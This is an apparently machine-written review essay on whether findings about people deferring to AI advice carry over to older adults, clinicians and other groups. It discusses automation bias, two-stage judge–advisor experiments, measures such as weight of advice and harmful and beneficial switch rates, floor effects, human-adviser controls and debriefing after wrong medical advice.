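# How age, clinical expertise and cultural background affect deference to AI advice

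## Deference to AI advice and the problem of student samples

People defer to AI advice when they form or change a judgement because an AI system or robot recommended it. Researchers study this mostly through experiments in which participants either answer a question, see the system's recommendation and answer again, or see the recommendation before making a single choice. The participants are usually university students or people paid to take online studies. But much real advice will go to older adults managing their own medicines, clinicians reading scans and relatives looking after someone at home, many of them in countries where few such experiments have taken place. It is largely unknown whether the results hold for them.

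*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2025), for example, studied a home healthcare robot, a talking head with a humanlike face. The 176 online participants watched a video filmed from the viewpoint of a fictional user who has just come home from a mindfulness class. The robot logs the class and then says that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers that the medicine is due at 5 pm. Participants were asked to put themselves in the user's place and say when they would take it. Of the 166 who picked one of the two times, 113 (68%) picked the robot's.

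The researchers had filmed four versions, varying how sociable the robot was and whether it explained where its information came from. Neither difference had a significant effect on the choice. The choice was much more closely tied to how people explained the mismatch. Among the 63 who put it down to the user, who might have misremembered or changed a setting and forgotten, 87% followed the robot. Among the 35 who blamed the robot, 46% did, and among the 35 who suspected that somebody else had altered the schedule, 34% did. The questionnaire asked for the choice before the explanation, so the explanation may not have driven the choice. Someone who had already opted for 4 pm had a reason to decide that the user's memory was at fault.

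These participants were not students and averaged 41 years of age, but most were not the people a medication robot would be built for. They were weighing a stranger's recollection, not their own, against a machine's record. A woman of eighty who has taken the same tablet at five o'clock for six years would be relying on her own memory, and it isn't obvious whether she would follow the robot more often or less.

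### Following advice, trusting it and being misled by it

Wang and colleagues go too far in describing their result as overtrust, because the video never shows which time was correct. If a partner had changed the schedule to 4 pm after a call from the pharmacy, the 53 people who stuck with 5 pm were wrong.

Following AI advice is often sensible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. In a colonoscopy trial, computer-aided detection raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. Doctors who had dismissed the system's suggestions would have lost those gains. The review also covers smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply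 when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right alone and an AI system gets 90% right. If the person always follows the system, their accuracy rises to 90%. They will get some cases wrong that they would have got right without help, but they will make fewer mistakes overall. A high rate of deference is therefore not evidence of a problem by itself. Only deference to wrong advice is an error, and researchers can detect it only if they know which advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

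Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of mistake that result. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, such as taking a tablet an hour early because a robot mistakenly said it was due. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, such as missing a dose because the robot gave no reminder. Experiments in which the system always gives an answer can detect only errors of commission.

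The type of automation bias also matters when comparing different groups of people. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes weak automation bias, where users never consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, where they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A nurse at the end of a long shift is presumably more prone to the weak form, while someone who remembers 5 pm clearly but has come to doubt her memory is more prone to the strong form.

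The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* defines it as preferring human judgement after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even where the algorithm does better than people on average. This definition excludes participants who distrust a system before they have seen it fail.

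Trusting a system is also different from following it. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Following is behaviour, and as Raees and Papangelis point out, a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. In the medication study, people who followed the robot rated its performance at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 7, and people who sided with the user's memory rated it at 4.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust may still matter, since the gap ran in the expected direction. But if a survey finds that older people, or nurses, or Japanese respondents trust AI less, we can infer rather little about what they will do when a machine contradicts them.

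### Who takes part in the experiments

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined deference among participants controlling a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol that meant enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. It disagreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

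The experimenters ran the task twice, with quite different people.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates, for course credit | 423 US adults from the recruitment site Prolific, for $4.50 |
| Setting | Laboratory | Online |
| Mean age | 21.3 | 42.2 |
| Women | 78.5% | 42.8% |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
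| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed, it was right exactly when the participant was wrong. Most first answers were correct, so most of the robot's objections were bad advice, and people followed them more often than not. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer (98.8% in the laboratory), which makes it hard to attribute the reversals to simple indecision.

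The older sample reversed more often, by nine percentage points, but this doesn't show an effect of age. The online participants also worked on their own screens, met a partly different set of robots, included far more men and were less accurate to begin with, and any of these differences could account for the gap. In UC Merced's news item on the work, *Study* (2024), Holbrook presented the experiments as a test of a general question, and the item names police officers and paramedics among those to whom the results could apply. The paper is more careful. Neither experiment recruited people for relevant expertise, and the paper recommends that future samples include people who have it, such as military, police or emergency medical personnel.

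Studies of AI advice usually recruit lay people. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used lay people or crowd workers, and 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to their knowledge. About half of the studies mentioned this limitation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers experiments with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. At least 61.8% of those experiments used lay people, mostly from Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and 8.8% used experts in the subject of the images.

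Robot studies tend to recruit younger people. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human–robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of the 391 studies that gave a mean age, 134 had a mean of 24 or below. Three quarters of the reported study locations were in Western countries, and most studies that reported participants' education had recruited highly educated people.

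"Student samples" is therefore a slightly inaccurate name for the problem. Online panels have raised the average age to around forty in studies like the two above, but people who answer surveys for money are at ease with computers, so the panels still leave out people who are not. Any eighty-year-olds on Prolific are unusual for their age. Critics who object only to the use of undergraduates will miss this gap.

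Researchers often acknowledge that their own samples are narrow. *The Development of Overtrust*, a robot experiment in which a fictional cat's life was at stake, had mostly young participants with an academic background. According to its discussion section, more diverse samples are needed, but there is no obvious sign that overtrust would be rarer among older or non-academic people. This guess is reasonable, though the experiment provides no evidence for it.

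### How students differ from the people who will get the advice

Knowledge of the task is the most obvious difference. A pharmacist can spot a tenfold overdose that a psychology student would miss. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI advice, particularly as tasks get harder, and Romeo and Conti note that experience may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. The drone task removes this difference by design, because no participant has prior expertise in remembering which photograph had a tick on it. People can also have relevant knowledge without the job title. A daughter who has managed her father's medicines for years may know no pharmacology but still be the first to notice that the schedule is wrong.

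Confidence needs separate consideration because people can be confident and wrong. In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The gap was nearly the same in the online sample. A group that is more confident than students about a task should therefore defer less often, to good advice as well as bad. An older adult who worries about her memory may be less confident than her accuracy warrants, while a senior doctor may be overconfident.

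Exposure to AI could either reduce or increase deference. Someone who uses these systems daily has seen them fail, but may also have got into the habit of accepting what they produce. Romeo and Conti describe how people trust automation more, and check it less, as it becomes more accurate. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been taught about AI.

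Students also bear less responsibility for their decisions than clinicians or caregivers do. An undergraduate gets the course credit whatever happens to the imaginary civilians, whereas a clinician can be held to account as a licensed professional, and a caregiver has to live with the person who took the wrong tablet. Stakes do seem to matter, since Raees and Papangelis describe work in which people over-relied less when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they were judging the mood of a tweet. But responsibility may not always make people check more. Where a hospital has officially adopted a system, following it may feel safer to a doctor who expects to have to explain her decision later.

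Finally, cognitive resources depend on both a person's abilities and the demands of the situation. Older adults do worse on average at tasks like holding eight rapid images in mind, so an older group would probably enter the drone experiment with lower accuracy and more reason to accept help. But a healthy thirty-year-old nurse can be short of attention too. Romeo and Conti identify cognitive overload as a main reason people fail to verify a system's recommendations, and a ward imposes much more of it than a quiet laboratory with one task on the screen.

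For most groups, these differences have opposing effects on deference. An experienced doctor has more knowledge and more responsibility than a student, and perhaps less time. Nobody can work out the combined effect by reasoning alone, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to student results to make them fit another group.

### Whether the effect exists and whether it is larger

Someone who asks whether a finding "generalises" to older adults may be asking whether the effect exists among them at all, so that some older adults also drop correct answers when a machine's advice contradicts them. They may also be asking whether the effect is larger or smaller than among students. This second question is whether age is a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size of an effect.

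Researchers can show that the effect exists by testing only the new group, provided that they have something to compare the advice with. Holbrook and colleagues could use the trials in which the robot agreed. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested 62 US military cadets with a mean age of 19, who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser and then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After a first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with the human. This study had a weaker comparison because every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come simply from answering the same question twice.

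Estimating how much groups differ in deference requires far more data. The two shares in the cadet study were 49% and 48%, but the groups were so small that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to about 27 in the robot's. A comparison of 41 older adults with 21 students would be just as imprecise. It would also need to give both groups the same task, setting and adviser. The two drone experiments shared the task and the random advice, but one took place in a laboratory and the other online, with a partly different set of robots.

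A care home deciding whether to warn residents about a medication robot can act on evidence that people defer to AI advice. To decide whether residents need more protection than staff, it needs to compare how strongly each group defers, and the result can depend on the measure. A group that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose to bad advice, so it can give up fewer in total and still be easier to mislead.

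## Choosing a measure of deference that works across groups

Researchers can tell whether advice changed someone's answer only if they know what the answer was before. Most experiments on deference therefore use a two-stage procedure, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system. People answer before and after they see the advice, and often rate their confidence each time.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this procedure with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each of 16 reviews, saw the AI's classification, and then classified the review again. The AI misclassified half of the reviews. Participants got no feedback on these 16, so they had to judge each AI answer by their own reading of the review.

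Agreement is ambiguous unless researchers know what the person answered before seeing the AI's advice. If a doctor's diagnosis matches the AI's, she may have adopted it or reached it herself. Even with that first answer, researchers can't infer reliance from cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. They need cases in which the two initially disagreed.

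Raees and Papangelis found the two-stage procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It may understate deference in ordinary use, because real software often shows the AI's answer straight away, and people who have already committed to an answer may take less advice. This matters less when comparing groups, provided that committing to an answer first affects the groups equally.

### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

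weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

If a participant's first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers drop these trials, since they contain no information about deference. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students in Osaka to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, and gave them advice from ChatGPT or from fellow students. They dropped 116 of 2,610 trials. The number of dropped trials is worth reporting for each group, because if the advice is good, a knowledgeable group will match it more often and lose more trials.

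Weights below 0 or above 1 are harder to handle. In the example above, a final answer of 35 gives −0.25 because the person moved away from the advice, and a final answer of 70 gives 1.5 because they overshot it. Some of these answers are real reactions, and others are typing errors. A small gap between the first answer and the advice can also produce extreme values. With a first answer of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 64, the weight is 3, even though the person moved by only six points.

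There is no standard rule for these cases. Fu and Hanaki kept negative values. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, clipped values at 5 in either direction. Bailey, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The weight of advice in older age*, removed values beyond 1.3 in either direction.

Bailey and colleagues asked Australians aged 18 to 37 and 62 to 84 to estimate weekly rents in Melbourne, and their exclusion rules removed a larger share of the older group's trials. They first removed final estimates below $100 or above $4,000 as probable typing errors, which took out about 3% of the older adults' trials and 0.2% of the younger adults'. The 1.3 rule then removed nearly 5% and about 3%, respectively. Altogether, the older group lost around 7.5% of its trials and the younger group around 3%. These losses are small, but if some of the discarded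 answers were real overreactions to advice, the remaining data make the older adults look steadier than they were. Researchers should fix the rule before they see the data, report what each group lost, and check whether the result holds if they set stray values to 0 or 1 instead of deleting them.

A mean weight of 0.5 could also come from two different kinds of group: one in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or one in which half the people adopt it and half ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measured the share of answers that changed separately from how far those answers moved. When people had to date paintings, they changed 52.3% of their answers after advice labelled as AI and 46.0% after the same advice labelled as human. Among the answers that changed, the label made no significant difference to how far they moved.

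Fu and Hanaki made a similar split and found that people whose first answers were further from the advice were more likely to move toward it, but those who moved went a smaller fraction of the way. So two groups can differ in their average weight of advice just because one starts further from the advice. Bailey and colleagues tried to prevent this by having everyone estimate the rents of nine practice apartments and showing them the real rents afterwards. They also measured how far each group's first estimates were from the real rents, which any comparison of this kind should do.

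### Yes-or-no answers

For questions with right and wrong answers, studies use several measures under various names. Four of them matter most for comparing groups.

| Measure | Calculation | Name in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switch rate | Of the cases the person first got right and the AI got wrong, the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer | 1 minus "relative self-reliance" |
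| Beneficial switch rate | Of the cases the person first got wrong and the AI got right, the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer | "Relative AI reliance" |
| Agreement with wrong advice | Of all the cases the AI got wrong, the share in which the final answer matches the AI's | Often "over-reliance" |
| Fall in accuracy | On the cases the AI got wrong, the percentage right before advice minus the percentage right after it | Sometimes only the accuracy after advice |

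Suppose novices and experts each judge 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong in every one. Before seeing its advice, novices get 40 cases right and experts get 80. Each group then abandons a quarter of its right answers and keeps all its wrong ones. Novices give up 10 right answers and finish with 30, while experts give up 20 and finish with 60. With only two possible answers, every wrong answer matches the AI's, so novices end up agreeing with it in 70 cases and experts in 40.

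| | Novices | Experts | Which group looks more deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 40 | 80 | |
| Right after advice | 30 | 60 | |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 70% | 40% | Novices |
| Fall in accuracy | 10 points | 20 points | Experts |
| Harmful switch rate | 10/40 = 25% | 20/80 = 25% | Neither |

The three measures can lead to three different conclusions from the same data, even when each is calculated correctly. The novices' 70% includes 60 cases that they would have got wrong without AI. The experts' accuracy falls further because they had twice as many right answers to lose. Only the harmful switch rate allows for these different starting points, so it is the best of the three for comparing how easily wrong advice misleads each group. The fall in accuracy is still the right figure for a hospital that wants to know how many patients would lose a correct diagnosis,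 and that number is higher among the experts' patients.

This problem arose in a Swedish experiment. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary-care doctors and medical students, who chose between three diagnoses for each. The participants assessed all the photographs first unaided and then again, in a new order, with diagnoses that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these 21 diagnoses, three of which were wrong.

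On those three photographs, students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, and that of doctors with at least 11 years of experience fell from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors lost slightly more in percentage points (20 against 18), but the students lost about half of their initial accuracy and the doctors a little over a third. A reader who saw only the fall in percentage points would conclude that experience gave no protection.

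Hedman and colleagues concluded that the most experienced doctors were not misled, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-point fall. They relied on an "automation bias" index, on which values above 1 are supposed to show that the AI misled people. These doctors scored 0.9. The index seems to be the number of right answers that people abandoned divided by the number they kept, since the totals for all participants were 174 and 148 and the overall index was 1.2. If so, a score of 0.9 means that the most experienced doctors abandoned nearly half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

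The paper also gives the counts behind the index for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. When the AI was wrong, participants as a whole abandoned 174 of 322 right answers (54%). This is an upper limit on the harmful switch rate, because there were three possible diagnoses and some people may have switched to one the AI had not favoured. When the AI agreed with a right answer, participants still abandoned it 9% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often people change their minds for no good reason.

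### Reading the two switch rates together

A low harmful switch rate could mean that people recognise bad advice, or that they rarely take any advice. The beneficial switch rate helps to distinguish these explanations. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a harmful switch rate of 28% and a beneficial switch rate of 30%. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so there is little sign that they could tell the difference, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 28% rate as a sign that they could. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI had a harmful switch rate of 31% and a beneficial switch rate of 39%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

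The eardrum study's results look similar. Participants corrected 51% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and abandoned 54% of their right answers when it was wrong. This comparison is rougher because the photographs with wrong advice were also harder.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this distinction by measuring two losses against a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. One comes from following advice too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. The distinction matters for groups because the two losses need different remedies. A prompt to look for errors may help nurses who follow a system too readily but can spot its errors when they look. The same prompt will only make nurses who can't spot the errors reject good advice along with the bad.

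Some studies merge the two rates into a "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside other measures. The fraction measures how often people defer, but not whether they are right to. It can also differ between two groups with the same harmful and beneficial rates. Experts disagree with an AI mainly when it is wrong, so their fraction is closer to the harmful rate, while novices disagree mainly when they are wrong themselves, so theirs is closer to the beneficial rate.

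### Floor effects

If someone would have got a case wrong without the AI, bad advice cannot lower their accuracy on it. This creates a floor effect, in which a group with low unaided accuracy has little room to fall. If novices had got only 5 of the 100 cases right alone, their accuracy could have dropped by at most 5 points, even if they had followed the AI every time.

Dividing by the number of right answers, as the harmful switch rate does, removes only part of the problem, because a weak group's right answers are more likely to be lucky guesses. The students in the eardrum study got 35% right on the photographs where the AI was wrong, and guessing among the three diagnoses would give 33%. People have no reason to defend a guess, so the students' high rate of abandoned answers may reflect only how little they knew about those eardrums, not their attitude to AI.

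The cases also differ, because the 40 that novices get right will be mostly easy, whereas the experts' 80 include hard ones on which even an expert may waver. A fairer comparison uses cases that most people in both groups can solve unaided, which researchers can identify by testing the cases on a few members of each group beforehand. The beneficial switch rate can be hard to measure in experts, who may give too few wrong answers for researchers to see whether good advice corrects them.

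*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided a floor effect by choosing questions for each person individually. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions. Each student later received wrong advice on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Accuracy on these selected questions therefore started at 100%, and 29% of students changed to the wrong answer. In this design, the harmful switch rate, the agreement with wrong advice and the fall in accuracy are always equal. The drawback is that each group is tested on questions it finds easy, which may differ between groups. A comparison of nurses with pharmacists would show how each group responds to wrong advice when confident, but not how they respond to wrong advice about the same prescription.

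Differences in confidence also complicate comparisons, because unsure people change their answers more often even without good reason. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance with the formula (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's first confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate ranges from zero for someone who is certain to 50% for someone who has no idea. In their first experiment, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, and the formula gave an average chance rate of 40%. For the confident answers described above, it gave under 3%. A raw switch rate of 45% would therefore be barely above chance in the first case and far above it in the second. Where groups differ in confidence, researchers could check the estimate by asking some members of each group the same questions twice with no advice in between.

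### Why trust ratings are no substitute

Questionnaires are cheaper than measuring behaviour, but how much people say they trust a system can differ widely from how often they follow it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students talked to an AI assistant that argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and they saw the correct answer each time. On a fifth question, 61% still ended up with the answer the assistant recommended. Afterwards, these students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

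Students had little confidence on the fifth question, so much of the 61% could be chance, though it was still significantly above the estimated chance rate. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have described this group as wary.

Trust and behaviour are somewhat related. *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking study from 2026, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. Oddly, the same study reports negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35, within each of the groups given different explanations. A person's general readiness to trust may be an even poorer guide to behaviour, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which this readiness did not predict reliance on AI.

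The mismatch arises partly because people follow advice for reasons other than trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that AI systems hallucinate and reason shallowly, but they still relied on these systems heavily, partly because asking a machine had social advantages over asking a human expert. Such reasons may well vary by group. A junior doctor might consult a chatbot she distrusts rather than wake a consultant, and a retired man might ignore one he trusts because his daughter handles his medicines. In comparisons between countries, a translated question may also mean something different to the people answering it.

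Trust ratings are still worth collecting, because they may help to explain a difference in behaviour once researchers have found one.

### How often the advice should be wrong

Researchers need wrong advice to measure the harmful switch rate, and a realistic AI system doesn't give much of it. The made-up AI in the eardrum study was right 86% of the time, which is plausible for a good product. But it gave only three wrong diagnoses, and many participants would have missed those anyway, so each person contributed only about 1.2 cases to the harmful switch rate. The hotel-review experiment showed each person eight wrong verdicts and got several times as much information per person.

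Participants may stop listening to an assistant if they notice that it is often wrong, but whether they notice seems to depend on feedback. Jones and colleagues gave students an assistant that was either always right or always wrong on four questions. On a fifth question, it argued against a correct answer that the student was sure of. Among students who had seen the correct answers along the way, the reliable assistant persuaded 67% and the unreliable one 21%. Among those who had not, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. So researchers who withhold feedback can probably include many wrong answers without lay participants noticing.

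Experts can recognise errors without feedback, so the same advice may leave them with a different opinion of the system than novices have. After half an hour with an AI that is wrong half the time, a student may notice nothing unusual, while a radiologist may find the errors absurd and discount the good advice too. One precaution is to ask all participants at the end how often they think the AI was wrong. Another is to tell them all the same accuracy in advance, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did when they described their advice as 80% accurate, though the figure should be true.

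The error rate also determines whether the AI appears to help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't count over-reliance and only compare people's accuracy with and without the AI. In the eardrum study, accuracy rose by 16 points when the AI was right (from 67% to 83%) and fell by 16 points when it was wrong (from 41% to 25%). Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% only because 18 of the 21 diagnoses were right. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had reacted the same way, overall accuracy would not have changed. So if two groups saw different error rates, the difference in their accuracy gains is weak evidence that AI support helps one group more than the other.

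### Whether the wrong advice is plausible

The size of an expertise effect depends partly on which errors the researchers chose. Obvious errors, such as recommending insulin for a sprained ankle, will mislead nobody and would make every group look safe, while errors that only a specialist could catch would make everyone else look gullible.

The best source of wrong advice is probably the mistakes of a real system. Schemmer and colleagues trained a classifier that classified about 86% of reviews correctly, then selected equal numbers of its successes and failures. Participants saw errors that an AI had actually made, but more often than they would in practice. Hedman and colleagues invented their errors and attached them to photographs that people already found difficult (41% correct without help, against 67% for the rest). This makes it hard to tell how much of the harm came from the advice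 and how much from the difficulty of noticing that it was wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by matching the cases that get right and wrong advice for unaided accuracy, or by giving each case right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others.

How advice is presented also affects how plausible it seems. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot that argued for its answer in conversation changed 42% of students' confident and correct answers, while a bare statement of the same answer changed 17%. If a study gave doctors a one-line recommendation but had lay people chat with an assistant, a difference in deference between the groups could be due to the format as much as to the people.

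### Comparing AI advice with human advice

If older adults follow an AI more often than younger adults do, the reason may be that they follow everybody's advice more often. Suppose that older participants change 60% of their answers after receiving advice, whether it comes from an AI or a person, while younger participants change 45% in both cases. The older group takes advice more often by 15 points, but neither group treats AI advice differently from human advice. A researcher who tested only AI advice would report that older people are more prone to defer to machines.

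The cleanest control is to give people the same advice under two labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues took the average answers of earlier participants, altered some to make them less accurate, and presented the result to one group as advice from an AI and to another as advice from a person, changing only the label and a small icon. On three of the four tasks, people were more likely to change their answers after AI advice, but on sarcasm detection they were more likely to do so after human advice (39.8%, against 34.0% after AI advice). Most participants also believed that humans were better at detecting sarcasm and that AI was better at the other three tasks. Two groups with different beliefs about what AI is good at could therefore differ in deference on one task but not on another.

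How persuasive an AI appears also depends on which human adviser it is compared with. In Fu and Hanaki's main experiment, students gave ChatGPT's advice much more weight than advice from fellow students (0.592 against 0.326), although the two were almost equally accurate. In further sessions in 2025, ChatGPT's advice got slightly less weight than advice from linguists (0.505 against 0.551). A study of patients should probably compare AI with a doctor or pharmacist, and a study of doctors should probably compare it with a colleague. The date of testing matters too, because ChatGPT's weight was lower in 2025 than in the earlier sessions, which Fu and Hanaki attribute to changing beliefs about AI. If an older group were tested in 2023 and a younger one in 2025, the difference between them would reflect that change as well as any effect of age.

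A control with real human advisers can measure how persuasive an AI's arguments are compared with a person's. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues had either GPT-5 or another participant argue for an answer in a text chat, without telling the person being advised which one it was. The AI won agreement 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Since the people being advised didn't know the source, the gap reflects what the advisers wrote and not how people feel about AI. Both kinds of control are useful, but only the one with identical advice shows whether a group treats a recommendation differently because it came from a machine.

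### Debriefing after wrong medical advice

Participants who get wrong advice may leave the study quite sure it is right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after they talked to the assistant, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. A false belief about a canoe in a physics puzzle does no harm, but a woman who looks after her husband could harm him if she leaves a study believing that two of his medicines are safe together when they are not.

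Researchers usually have to wait until the end of a study to correct the errors, because feedback changes how people treat the next piece of advice. They also can't announce beforehand which advice will be wrong. The correction needs to be specific. Jones and colleagues told students in the consent form that the study involved some deception. Afterwards they explained that the adviser had been an AI instructed to argue for set answers, some of them false, and gave each student a list of every question with its correct answer.

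For medical advice, a list on a screen is probably not enough. Participants should go through each item on which the advice was wrong and repeat the right answer, and older adults and caregivers should also get the right answers on paper to take home. Clinicians and students need the same care, because a medical student who has seen a bulging eardrum labeled with the wrong diagnosis may remember that diagnosis when a real child comes in with earache.

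## Older and younger adults given advice on a screen

There are good reasons to expect older adults to defer more than younger adults, and some to expect the opposite. Processing speed and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, both decline with age on average. Taking advice saves the effort of working out an answer. Psychologists call handing mental work to an outside aid, such as a written reminder or a chatbot, "cognitive offloading". On this basis, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* that older adults would change their minds more often than younger adults when an AI system disagreed with them.

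Weaker working memory could also make it harder to recognize a bad adviser. According to *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, users rely on working memory to notice an error, remember it well enough to lower their opinion of the system, and think of something else to do. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* adds the social explanation that trust tends to rise with age and people who trust more take more advice.

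But the wish to save effort could also lower deference, a possibility Tamura and colleagues considered before they settled on the offloading prediction. Once people have given an answer, keeping it takes no effort, whereas weighing an argument against it and admitting a mistake is hard. The effect may therefore depend on the procedure. People who see a recommendation before they have thought about a question save effort by accepting it. In a two-stage experiment, which most of the studies below used, people have already answered when they see the advice, so they may save effort by keeping their answer.

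Knowledge and confidence should make older adults harder to sway, but only on some tasks. Someone who has rented flats for fifty years may know what a flat is worth, but that won't help her with a chatbot's settings. Older people also aren't reliably more confident. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, they were surer of their moral judgements than students were, but *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* (Leon, Weidemann and Bailey, 2025) reports that confidence fell with age in an online experiment on advice-taking, both before and after the advice. The effect of unfamiliarity with AI is even harder to predict, because someone who has never used a chatbot may dismiss its answers or assume that it knows everything.

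### Advice from people

In the rent-estimation experiment by Bailey and colleagues, older adults gave advice more weight than younger adults did. The 57 younger participants were students with a mean age of 20, and the 56 older participants, mostly community volunteers, had a mean age of 72. All lived in Sydney, so few would have known Melbourne rents well. Each person estimated 72 rents, half with advice attributed to an estate agent and half with advice attributed to someone with no experience of the market. The advice was always the real rent. Both age groups gave the "expert" more weight than the "novice". The difference between the age groups was much larger for novice advice (p < .001) than for expert advice, where it narrowly missed significance (p = .051).

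Bailey and colleagues suggest that older adults are worse at taking an adviser's quality into account, perhaps because of cognitive decline, but their data support this only weakly. Older adults with poorer working memory did rate the novice's advice as more valuable (r = −0.41), but none of the cognitive scores significantly predicted how much weight people gave advice. The labels were also misleading, because the novice's figures were exactly as good as the estate agent's. As a result, participants who ignored the labels ended up closer to the truth than those who relied on them.

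Bailey and colleagues suggest that older adults may have accepted the novice's figures because they knew enough about rents to see that the figures were sensible. They report that the older group's first estimates were more accurate. However, they seem to have measured accuracy in the main task by subtracting the real rent from each estimate and averaging the results, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out. On average, older adults guessed about $6 too high and younger adults about $18 too low. The older group was less biased, but its individual guesses could still have been further from the advice, and that distance can itself change how much weight people give the advice.

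The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that older people want others to decide for them. Earlier surveys had found that they were more likely to delegate or postpone decisions. But when Bailey and colleagues asked participants to rate their preference from 1 (deciding with help) to 7 (deciding on their own), older adults averaged 5.6 and students 4.0, even though the older adults took more advice in the rent task. Leon, Weidemann and Bailey also found that the older people were, the less they said they avoided decisions.

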